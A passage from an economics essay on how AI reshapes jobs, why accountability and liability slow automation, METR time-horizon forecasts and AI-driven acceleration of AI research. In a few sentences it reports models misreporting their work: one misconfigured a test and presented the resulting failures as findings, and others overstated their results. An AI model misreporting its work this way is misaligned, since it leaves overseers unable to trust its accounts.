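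The employment figures support this better than the pay figures do. A reader commented on Silicon Continent that average pay also rises when the worst-paid agents leave. If one agent earns $700 a week and another earns $1,100, the average rises from $900 to $1,100 when the first one quits, though nobody has had a raise. Garicano writes that the remaining agents earn more per hour, but weekly earnings also depend on hours. Agents also came under pressure in 2002, when the large US airlines stopped paying them base commissions, which gave agents a reason to charge customers fees. The airlines could do this partly because customers could book online, so the effects of online booking and the commission cuts are hard to separate.

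To test the claim about pay, researchers would have to follow individual agents from the 1990s onwards and compare those who stayed with similar workers in other trades.

### Older theories of joint output, trust and decisions

Garicano, Li and Wu apply Ronald Coase's 1937 question about firms to the single job. Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each service from one another, and answered that using the market has its own costs. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that similar coordination costs limit how finely people specialise. Coy repeats Garicano's example of a historian who studies only 13 May 1775 and must constantly consult the specialists in 12 May and 14 May.

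The problem of undivided blame comes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who wrote in 1972 about two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. It is easy to see how much the pair loaded, but not how much each man contributed, so each can slack a little at the other's expense. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that the team needs a supervisor who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else.

A person working with AI is in some ways easier to measure, because a firm can run the software again on the same case and see what it produces alone. But this doesn't show what the person would have done alone, and software can change how people work, as the 2004 mammography experiment showed. A court, however, can assign blame without measuring anyone's contribution. US malpractice law holds the physician responsible with or without AI, and Texas holds the owner of a driving system responsible for traffic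 offences. Failing to divide blame causes problems mainly where no such rule exists, or where the rule blames someone who then refuses to rely on the machine.

In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Kenneth Arrow argues that buyers cannot inspect information before paying for it, because after the inspection they already have it, and that people who hold information have reasons to distort it. He thought that trust keeps this in check, but that people cannot easily buy trust, since anyone who has to buy it already has doubts. In Garicano's reading, trusting people means expecting that a betrayal would damage their reputation and that they will still be around to suffer the damage. He argues that an AI agent meets neither condition. But many customers already trust companies rather than individual employees, and a company that sells AI has a reputation to lose. Arrow's point applies more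 strongly inside a firm, where an employee may tell a manager something in confidence that she would not type into a system her employer can search.

Oliver Hart and John Moore studied decisions that contracts don't anticipate. Garicano's example is a building contract that sets a delivery date but doesn't say what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone must have the right to decide, which Hart and Moore called a residual decision right. Garicano adds that people accept a decision they dislike if the process seems fair and the person who made it can face consequences for it. When a product launch at the loudspeaker company Sonos failed, the chief executive lost his job and the company moved on.

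In Hart and Moore's theory, however, these rights belong to whoever owns the assets, and an owner can delegate them. The owner of a construction company could let software decide who gets the wall and overrule it in rare cases. The theory implies that some person or company must have the final say, but not that a firm needs as many managers as it has now.

### How firms redraw jobs

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) goes beyond the two-task model by letting employers choose which tasks make up each job. In its model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who also gives an expert easy tasks pays expert wages for easy work. But if someone else does those tasks, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Employers set job boundaries where these two costs balance.

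In this model, automation splits a job if the machine has a standardised interface, so that anyone can pass work to it without knowing the background. If running the machine takes knowledge that only the jobholder has, automation can broaden the job instead. AI may also change jobs without automating anything, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another left off.

Protecting one job can eliminate another. Suppose a paralegal on $40 an hour takes ten hours to summarise the documents in a lawsuit, for $400. AI can write the summary, but only the partner, who costs $300 an hour, knows which points matter. If she can get a good summary out of the AI in one hour, the firm saves $100 by giving her the task. Her knowledge of the case keeps her job whole but leaves the paralegal with nothing to do. Gans finds that a protected top job can eliminate the less expert role in this way.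 A forecaster who counted strong bundles and assumed that each one saved a job would miss the loss of the paralegal's job. The firm may also lose a way to train future partners, if it used such roles for that purpose.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gans argued that estimates of AI's effect on wages usually assume that each job keeps its old mix of activities. If employers rearrange the remaining activities, a skill that once had no effect on pay may come to determine most of it.

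*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. Whether to give a step to AI can depend more on its place in the sequence than on whether AI or a person does it better. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a report, and a person does the second slightly better than AI would. The person spends 10 minutes checking the first step, 15 doing the second and 10 checking the third, or 35 minutes in total. If AI does all three steps and the person spends 20 minutes checking only the final report, the person saves 15 minutes, even though AI is worse at the middle step.

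Checking a chain of automated tasks once can take less time than checking each task separately. In the earlier example of a 40-hour job, separate checks on eight automated tasks left 16 hours of work. If the eight tasks formed two chains and each chain needed a single two-hour check, the total would fall to 12 hours. Where a rule requires a person to approve every step, as Utah's did for each early renewal, the employer cannot save this time.

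Broad jobs waste skill because experts spend part of the day on easy work, while narrow jobs lose time in hand-offs. Demirer and colleagues find that AI makes broad jobs cheaper when it reduces the skill or time a task requires, and narrow jobs cheaper when it shortens hand-offs. The net effect could differ between workplaces, so their model does not predict in general whether AI will break up jobs.

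Some employers also leave old boundaries in place and gain little. Garicano and Paul Heaton studied US police departments that adopted crime-mapping computers in the 1990s and 2000s. Departments that only installed the technology did not reduce crime or solve more cases. Those that also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders accountable for results did better.

In some models, jobs survive automation even without separation costs. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) argue that if a technology automates only a few of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others, which softens the fall in demand for labour and may reverse it. Software that fills in an economist's expense reports frees time for research, whereas automatic telephone exchanges did nearly everything that operators did. In Freund and Mann (2025), the effects differ among workers in the same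 occupation. Those who specialise in processing information lose, while those who are better with customers gain as the job shifts towards customer work.

### Easier work and weaker incentives

An employer who keeps a person in a job for the sake of careful judgement still has to get the careful judgement. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model this as a problem of effort that no contract can specify. A careful worker always produces good output. A careless worker produces it only with probability *q*, so when the output is good the employer cannot tell which kind of worker produced it. The employer can withhold pay for bad output but cannot fine the worker. To make care worthwhile, the pay for good output must be at least

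(cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose careful work costs the worker the equivalent of $40 and always succeeds, while careless work costs $20 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the employer pays only for success, it must pay at least 20 / 0.4 = $50 to make careful work worthwhile. If AI then lowers the cost of careful work to $35 and of careless work to $10, the minimum rises to 25 / 0.4 = $62.50. The job has become easier, but the worker is also more tempted to hand in whatever the AI produces.

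Suppose good output is worth $100, bad output is worth nothing, and the worker could get $5 elsewhere. Before AI, the employer made $50 and the worker was $10 better off after the effort. With AI, the employer makes $37.50 if it pays for careful work. If it pays $15 and accepts careless work, it makes $45 on average and the worker ends up with $5. Both are then worse off than before AI. Fahn and colleagues call a job good if the employer pays for careful work and bad if it accepts careless work. In a bad job, the worker keeps the task but loses the discretion and responsibility for quality that went with it.

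The employer might prefer that nobody used AI, but it often can't tell who does. At any fixed pay, a worker is better off using AI.

The model assumes that AI helps careless work more than careful work. Fahn and colleagues support this with experiments on writing and customer support, in which weaker workers gained most. If AI became reliable enough to make careful checking much easier, the effect could reverse. The model also assumes that workers have nothing to lose beyond the day's pay. An auditor or a physician can lose a licence, which discourages carelessness even without a bonus, so accountability may be worth more to an employer after AI arrives. The model can be tested because it predicts that bonuses will shrink and pay differences will narrow among people who do the same tasks as before, especially where workers have few alternatives.

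### Putting risk into exposure scores

Some researchers have tried to adjust exposure scores for the danger of handing over a task. The International Monetary Fund's index does this for whole occupations, but the result depends heavily on its weights, and the right weights can't be determined from task data. Responsibility counts for only a sixth of the adjustment. If it were the only component, moving an occupation from the bottom of the responsibility scale to the top would remove the exposure entirely.

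The index also reduces exposure by degrees, while in the two-task model an employer either separates a task from the job or doesn't. If the adjustment cuts an occupation's exposure by a sixth, from 60 percent to 50 percent, the new figure might describe an average over many employers, but not any employer that keeps the bundle fully intact or breaks it up completely.

A further problem is that grave consequences do not always favour people. Driving is dangerous, but Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the danger has become a reason to automate. A better adjustment would use the difference in risk. Automation would pay if

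saving per task > (AI's error rate − the person's error rate) × average harm + cost of any required check

If automating a prescription renewal saved $5 and a serious error did $500,000 of harm, the savings would cover the harm only if AI made at most one more serious error per 100,000 renewals than physicians do, before counting any checks. Both quantities are in dollars, so nobody has to choose weights, but the error rates are hard to measure. Insurers know them for cars, but five months of Utah's trial did not come close to measuring them for renewals.

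Pizzinelli and colleagues used their index to compare countries and groups of workers, not to explain later changes in employment. Mouchel and colleagues gave their raters information about responsibility, compared the scores with observed use of AI, and found that the added context did little to improve the ranking of tasks. A direct test would be to check whether, among occupations with equal exposure, those rated higher for responsibility or Consequence of Error kept more jobs. Researchers would have to separate these ratings from the index's other components, because outdoor work or long training could otherwise produce the result.

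### Whether the rules can change

A reader who commented on Silicon Continent objected that the rules about who can be licensed or sued are "a policy artifact, not a law of nature", and noted that legislators have already begun to change them. The reader also argued that a bundle is strong only until its tasks become easy to separate, and that an AI system that remembers earlier conversations and copes with unexpected requests would make separating them easy.

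Garicano had anticipated the legal part of this objection. He wrote in the original post that AI could in principle acquire the standing of human managers, but that company registers, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build. "No equivalents exist for AI," he wrote, and a person will have to hold the residual decision rights until they do.

This answer is weaker for liability than for authority. Software cannot be a defendant, but the company that sells it can, and the law has long let people sue companies. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR pays for its errors, Waymo must prove it can cover damage, and Utah let AI renew prescriptions about three months after signing a contract. None of these required a new kind of legal person. Legislators only had to decide that a company could take on duties that a driver or a doctor used to have. Rules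 can also become stricter, as California's freeway order and the malpractice insurers' exclusions show, so forecasts should not assume that automation will only get easier.

Garicano's argument is stronger for decisions inside organisations. In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argues that colleagues share private knowledge only with people they trust, and that when they cannot judge a decision, they judge how someone reached it. A legislature can decide who pays for a mistake, but it can hardly order a sales department to accept a budget cut chosen by a program. Nobody knows how long such attitudes would last if AI made better decisions for several years, and customers did get used to cash machines.

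Garicano and the reader disagree less on the technical part than their exchange suggests. Garicano said in the same talk that the real threat to workers is unbundling, and that if coordination costs fall, AI will take more tasks and leave only the shell of a job. The reader expects these costs to fall quickly, while Garicano expects them to stay high in most careers.

### Measuring separation costs in advance

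The theory risks explaining any result after the fact, because a bundle can be called strong if the job survives and weak if it disappears. Garicano already had the employment figures when he classified accountants as a strong bundle and bookkeeping clerks as a weak one, and he finds both strong and weak bundles among travel agents.

People can disagree even about which tasks a job includes. According to Owens, Garicano said on a podcast that truck driving is close to a single task, since somebody else loads the truck and sets the route. Gittleman and Monaco counted inspections, paperwork, dealing with customers and often loading among the driver's duties. A defender of the theory could cite whichever description fits what happens to truckers.

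On Markus' Academy, Garicano acknowledges that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that direct evidence of how AI changes the bundling of tasks within real projects is still limited.

An experiment could measure the separation cost *k* directly, without using AI. A bank could randomly assign some clients to a manager who does both the research and the meeting, and others to a manager who relies on a colleague's research. The difference in time, errors and lost business would be *k*. This would be an upper limit on the separation cost with AI if, as Garicano believes, handing work to AI is easier than handing it to a colleague. Radiology departments could run a similar test by giving some readers the full clinical record and others only the scan.

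Evidence from existing markets is easier to gather. If hospitals buy scan readings from outside firms, or companies hire freelancers for one part of a job, the price and quality of that work show what is lost by separating it from the rest of the job. To study blame, researchers could ask insurers what they would charge to cover a task with and without a person's signature. They could also list the laws that require a signature, with the date of each.

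O\*NET has some of the relevant data for all occupations. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used its survey answers on how often workers do 12,495 tasks to estimate each task's share of a job. These estimates show whether a job consists mostly of one activity, though they rest on the assumption that tasks within an occupation take equally long. A job can also have many tasks that are easy to separate, and O\*NET's rating of how freely workers make decisions may be a better guide to that. In *The Demand for Coordination*, Dessein and Santos concluded from an earlier model that employees' discretion limits the division of labour more than the importance of coordination does. An assembly line, for example, needs a lot of coordination, but rules can provide it in advance.

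Researchers would then have to publish their classification before AI reaches the jobs and compare occupations with similar exposure and similar growth in demand. If jobs with high measured separation costs lost as many workers as the others, the theory would be wrong about employment. If they lost fewer, researchers would still need the separate measures of spillovers, unpredictable demand and blame to tell whether accountability contributed.

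## AI timelines based on task performance

A high separation cost can keep a job whole after AI has learned to do its tasks, but it doesn't help predict when AI will learn them. Forecasters of AI timelines try to estimate that capability date, which may come well before the adoption date, when AI is doing most of the work. Many are most interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Like researchers who build exposure scores, they usually start from a list of tasks, but they test AI on the tasks instead of asking someone to rate them.

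### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. It also pays skilled people to do most of them, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

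probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50 percent.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the task-completion time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by February 2026. A month earlier, she had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and she soon judged her software forecasts much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In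 May, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons now double about every four months and that progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

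The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

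The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts and guesswork. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but allowing for people's failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean that models improve by equal steps.

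### Comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers a wider range of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, include drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts within months of GDPval's release, yet the economic effects remained small.

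GDPval's graders have to be blind for the comparison of quality to be fair, but this also removes any influence of the author's standing. A client who receives a legal brief normally knows which firm wrote it and could sue that firm. GDPval also gives the model most of the background it needs, and the original test asked for one finished product without a conversation with the client. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's choice of fields. They think a benchmark for the best models should cover the work where AI will matter most, rather than follow shares of GDP or the O\*NET categories.

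Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked workers to judge AI's output on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They estimate that mid-2024 models produced acceptable work on about half of the tasks that take a person three to four hours, and that this rose to about 65 percent by the third quarter of 2025. On METR's tasks, 2024 models had time horizons of less than an hour. Success also fell much more gradually with task length than in METR's data, so they expect AI to improve across many tasks at once rather than master short tasks first and longer ones later. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most text tasks by 2029, but only at a minimally sufficient quality.

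### From a horizon to a date

Turning a horizon into a date for transformative AI takes several steps. Forecasters first extend the trend to a target length, and assume that an AI which reaches the target could do the work of a software engineer or an AI researcher. They then assume that it would speed up AI research, and that the resulting systems could do most other work too. METR's measurements directly support only the first step, which is simple arithmetic:

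time needed = log₂(target length / current horizon) × doubling time

Forecasts based on task length depend heavily on the length chosen as the target. Some forecasters choose a month of work, on the theory that an AI that can plan and correct itself for a month can do so indefinitely. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, written by an engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, sets the target at 100 person-years. He argues that people learn about the whole project from each part they finish, and that the skills he needed for a four-month prototype were useless for running a ten-year project with dozens of engineers. Starting from a two-hour horizon that doubles every seven months, he estimates that AI will reach the target in about 2035.

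Starting instead from 12 hours in February 2026 gives these dates:

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.8 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| 100 person-years (200,000 hours) | 14 | late 2030 | spring 2034 |

Whether someone expects AI to automate software engineering in 2027 or 2034 depends mostly on the target and the doubling time, and METR's data cannot determine the target. The measured horizon matters much less. Replacing 12 hours with either end of the interval for Opus 4.6 moves the dates by less than a year and a half.

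When METR published its first graph in 2025, Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, expected AI to handle multi-week tasks by late 2028. He argued that managers could then hire AI workers in much the same way as people. He thought real jobs had resisted automation because they involve working out what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and staying with a project for weeks. Longer time horizons might close these gaps in ability, but his argument includes nobody who answers for the project, except the human manager who provides "a little oversight". *METR Time Horizons* goes from the trend to a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) in fewer steps, while expecting the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

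Companies measure much shorter horizons in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation for September 2026 is tasks of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal figures of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The gap for OpenAI is about seven doublings, or more than two years of progress at four months per doubling.

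The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it sets the best models of the time against the ones the companies were using. For the same models, Naam's ratios fall to 33 and 41. Employees may also give agents tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal figures without reflecting any weakness in the agents. But the gap would remain large after any plausible correction. It has nothing to do with signatures or insurers, since the work takes place inside the companies that make the models.

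### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three tasks from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and asked whether he would use the result.

The first task was to rebuild a web page that lets visitors experiment with a complicated economic model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made a working page, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original, and some features were missing. Ho gave AI a 50 percent chance of succeeding by late 2027 or early 2028. The second task was to write an article from survey data. Claude Opus 4.5 offered explanations that the data did not support, and after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho would still rather have started again. He gave AI a 50 percent chance of succeeding at this task by late 2028 or early 2029.

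The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers, and Ho got ready to step in. He expected even odds of success by mid-2028.

All three failures were ordinary gaps in ability. Ho had to watch the publishing button because the agent was unreliable, and he would presumably stop watching an agent that made no more mistakes than he does. Readers would still blame Epoch AI for garbled footnotes, but that gives it a reason to want accurate footnotes, whether a person or an agent types them.

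Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If AI prepared better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, he and his colleagues would spend their time asking follow-up questions during the recording, which requires knowing what listeners will find interesting. He thinks people who equate a job with one task will predict automation too early. This is a good objection to short task lists, but asking follow-up questions is also a task, so a forecaster could add it to the list.

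Epoch AI has since tested AI models on more of its work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The researchers warn that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

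In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. That fits METR's advice to compare its time horizons with the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would have been poor judges of whether their work was ready.

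Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. It needed no licence or insurance policy to make this change, because it remains responsible for its charts however it makes them. These tests can therefore show little about accountability or liability in jobs where an outsider relies on a particular person's signature.

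### Three reasons why long horizons have not produced automation

Soon after METR published its first graph, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Its answer had three parts, and the functions that task counts leave out play a different role in each.

Differences in ability alone make horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. Measured on chess, AI would have had a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. On tasks that require operating a computer by sight, METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the recent speed-up appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models.

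The length of task a model can complete falls sharply as the required reliability rises. For the models of early 2025, β was close to 1, so they completed tasks a quarter as long as their horizon 80 percent of the time, and tasks about a hundredth as long 99 percent of the time. A 12-hour horizon would shrink to 3 hours at 80 percent and about 7 minutes at 99 percent. METR cautions that it cannot measure the 99 percent level well, and people fail at long tasks too. How often a machine fails is a technical matter, but the failure rate people accept depends partly on who pays for the failures. A programmer can run a test again after a mistake, whereas a prescription service with one serious error per thousand renewals would soon face ruinous claims.

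Finally, real tasks are bundled with other tasks and depend on context. AI can write a polite reply to a job offer, but it may lack information on whether the recipient wants the job. Epoch AI thinks that full automation of e-mail might require recording people's conversations, which would raise privacy problems. Better access to information would close much of this gap, but that access depends on other people's consent as well as on software. Some e-mails also commit the sender to something, so a reply accepting a job is useful only if the sender will turn up for work.

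### Tasks and occupations in surveys

Surveys of experts skip these steps and ask for dates directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50 percent date for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, was 2116, 69 years later.

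Many readers regard the gap between the two dates as an inconsistency. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so the dates should be close together. These readers doubt that respondents thought carefully about either question. The survey's design may also have widened the gap. Before asking about all labour, the survey asked about particular occupations, including surgeons and AI researchers, and had respondents name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a later date.

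Respondents may instead have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as having someone a court can hold responsible. The survey's wording is evidence against this. Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. Respondents who followed these instructions would have left out most of accountability and trust. They may still have considered the difficulty of combining many tasks into one job, but that is a limit on ability, which the first question should also have covered. The 69-year gap is therefore much better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of the value of the functions that task counts leave out.

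In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

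These dates are close to the earlier survey's date for tasks, although the panel considered occupations. The comparison is loose, because the panel left out physical work, used a high standard of performance, and answered after about two and a half more years of progress. The panel also predicted how well AI would perform, not whether anyone would let it take the job. The functions missing from task lists therefore cannot explain why the panel's dates are 15 to 20 years later than most dates in the table of horizons. The panel evidently doubted that the trend in software tasks would extend to every profession.

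### When the job is AI research

Many short timelines depend on automating one occupation, AI research. They assume that an AI able to do this research will improve itself and quickly gain the remaining abilities. The functions that task counts overlook should matter least in this occupation. Running a training experiment requires no licence, a failed experiment injures no patient who could sue, and the laboratory itself pays for the wasted computing time. It can therefore let an agent work unchecked as soon as it expects the savings to exceed the waste.

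METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the strongest evidence of a speed-up. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

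Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported the same month that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the laboratory's progress. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). If the other 12 percent took no human time and the 88 percent took as much as before, engineers would produce only about 14 percent more (1 / 0.88). The true gain could be larger, because agents probably also save time on the changes that people steer. The published figure doesn't show how often people stepped in because the agent had gone wrong and how often because someone had to approve the change. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google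 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Tests of research skill suggest that AI ability is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and handle 79 percent of checks on training runs, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run the company's models. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results.

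Models do much better at choosing experiments within a defined problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research tasks to 24 experts and to Claude Opus 5.5, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing good experiments is part of research judgement, so this result weakens the claim that judgement will remain out of AI's reach. The results of the two tests are compatible because inventing a new method requires an idea that isn't among the existing options. The gap in invention could close as quickly as the gap in choosing experiments did.

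Forecasters then have to turn faster research into a date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first link but only slightly strengthen the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest version of this objection, but computing power could still run short later. That would be a physical limit, unaffected by how well forecasters list tasks or whether a human signs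 off on the work.

Some decisions inside a laboratory resemble the functions that task lists omit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. AI may learn to do the first two, as the results on choosing experiments suggest. OpenAI presents the decision to pause or deploy partly as a question of human control, so it might keep a person in charge of that decision even if a model decided better. But a few such decisions take little time compared with the research, and a laboratory that fears falling behind competitors can spend less time on them.

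Outsiders have less control over this than patients have over Utah's prescription trial. They can't inspect most of Anthropic's evidence, so they have to rely on METR's reputation and whatever the company agrees to publish. The resulting lack of trust may make customers and regulators slower to accept what the laboratories build, and economists dispute how that would affect economic growth. But it doesn't stop a laboratory from using its own models for research. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research can therefore ignore accountability and liability with little loss of accuracy, as long as nobody outside the laboratory gains the power to halt the work.

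## How far unautomated functions could slow economic growth from AI

AI changes the economy only as far as customers, courts and insurers accept its work. If people must still check, sign and answer for some of that work, even a small share of it could hold back the rest. Economists call such a constraint a bottleneck or a weak link. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he also points out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

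### One formula, two answers

Suppose the economy needs two inputs. *H* is the work that only people can do, such as checking results and answering for them, and *A* is everything else. A standard formula combines them:

output = (0.1 × *H*^ρ + 0.9 × *A*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too, and the weights give human functions a tenth of initial spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers replace one input with the other when prices change. If σ is 1, then when one input gets cheaper, buyers use just enough more of it to keep its share of spending the same. If σ is below 1, they increase their use by less, and the cheaper input's share falls.

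Now AI multiplies *A* by 1,000 while *H* stays at 1. With an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to *H*^0.1 × *A*^0.9, and output rises about 500-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000), or about 9.9. Further AI improvements would hardly help, because the 0.1 remains even if *A* is infinite, so output can never pass 10.

Both calculations assume the same technology, but their answers differ fiftyfold because they use different values for the elasticity, which nobody has measured for accountability or trust. Laws can also change the elasticity. Where a rule requires a physician to read every scan, it is in effect zero, since AI cannot raise the number of finished readings beyond what physicians have time for. If the rule required them to read only one scan in ten, as Utah's agreement eventually would for prescription renewals, the same physicians could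 cover ten times as many.

The limit of 10 also assumes that the amount of human work stays fixed. If everyone whose work AI took over moved into the unautomated functions, ten times as many people would be doing them, and output would rise about 92-fold even with an elasticity of 0.5. Workers could plausibly move into checking invoices, but moving into work that needs a medical licence would take much longer.

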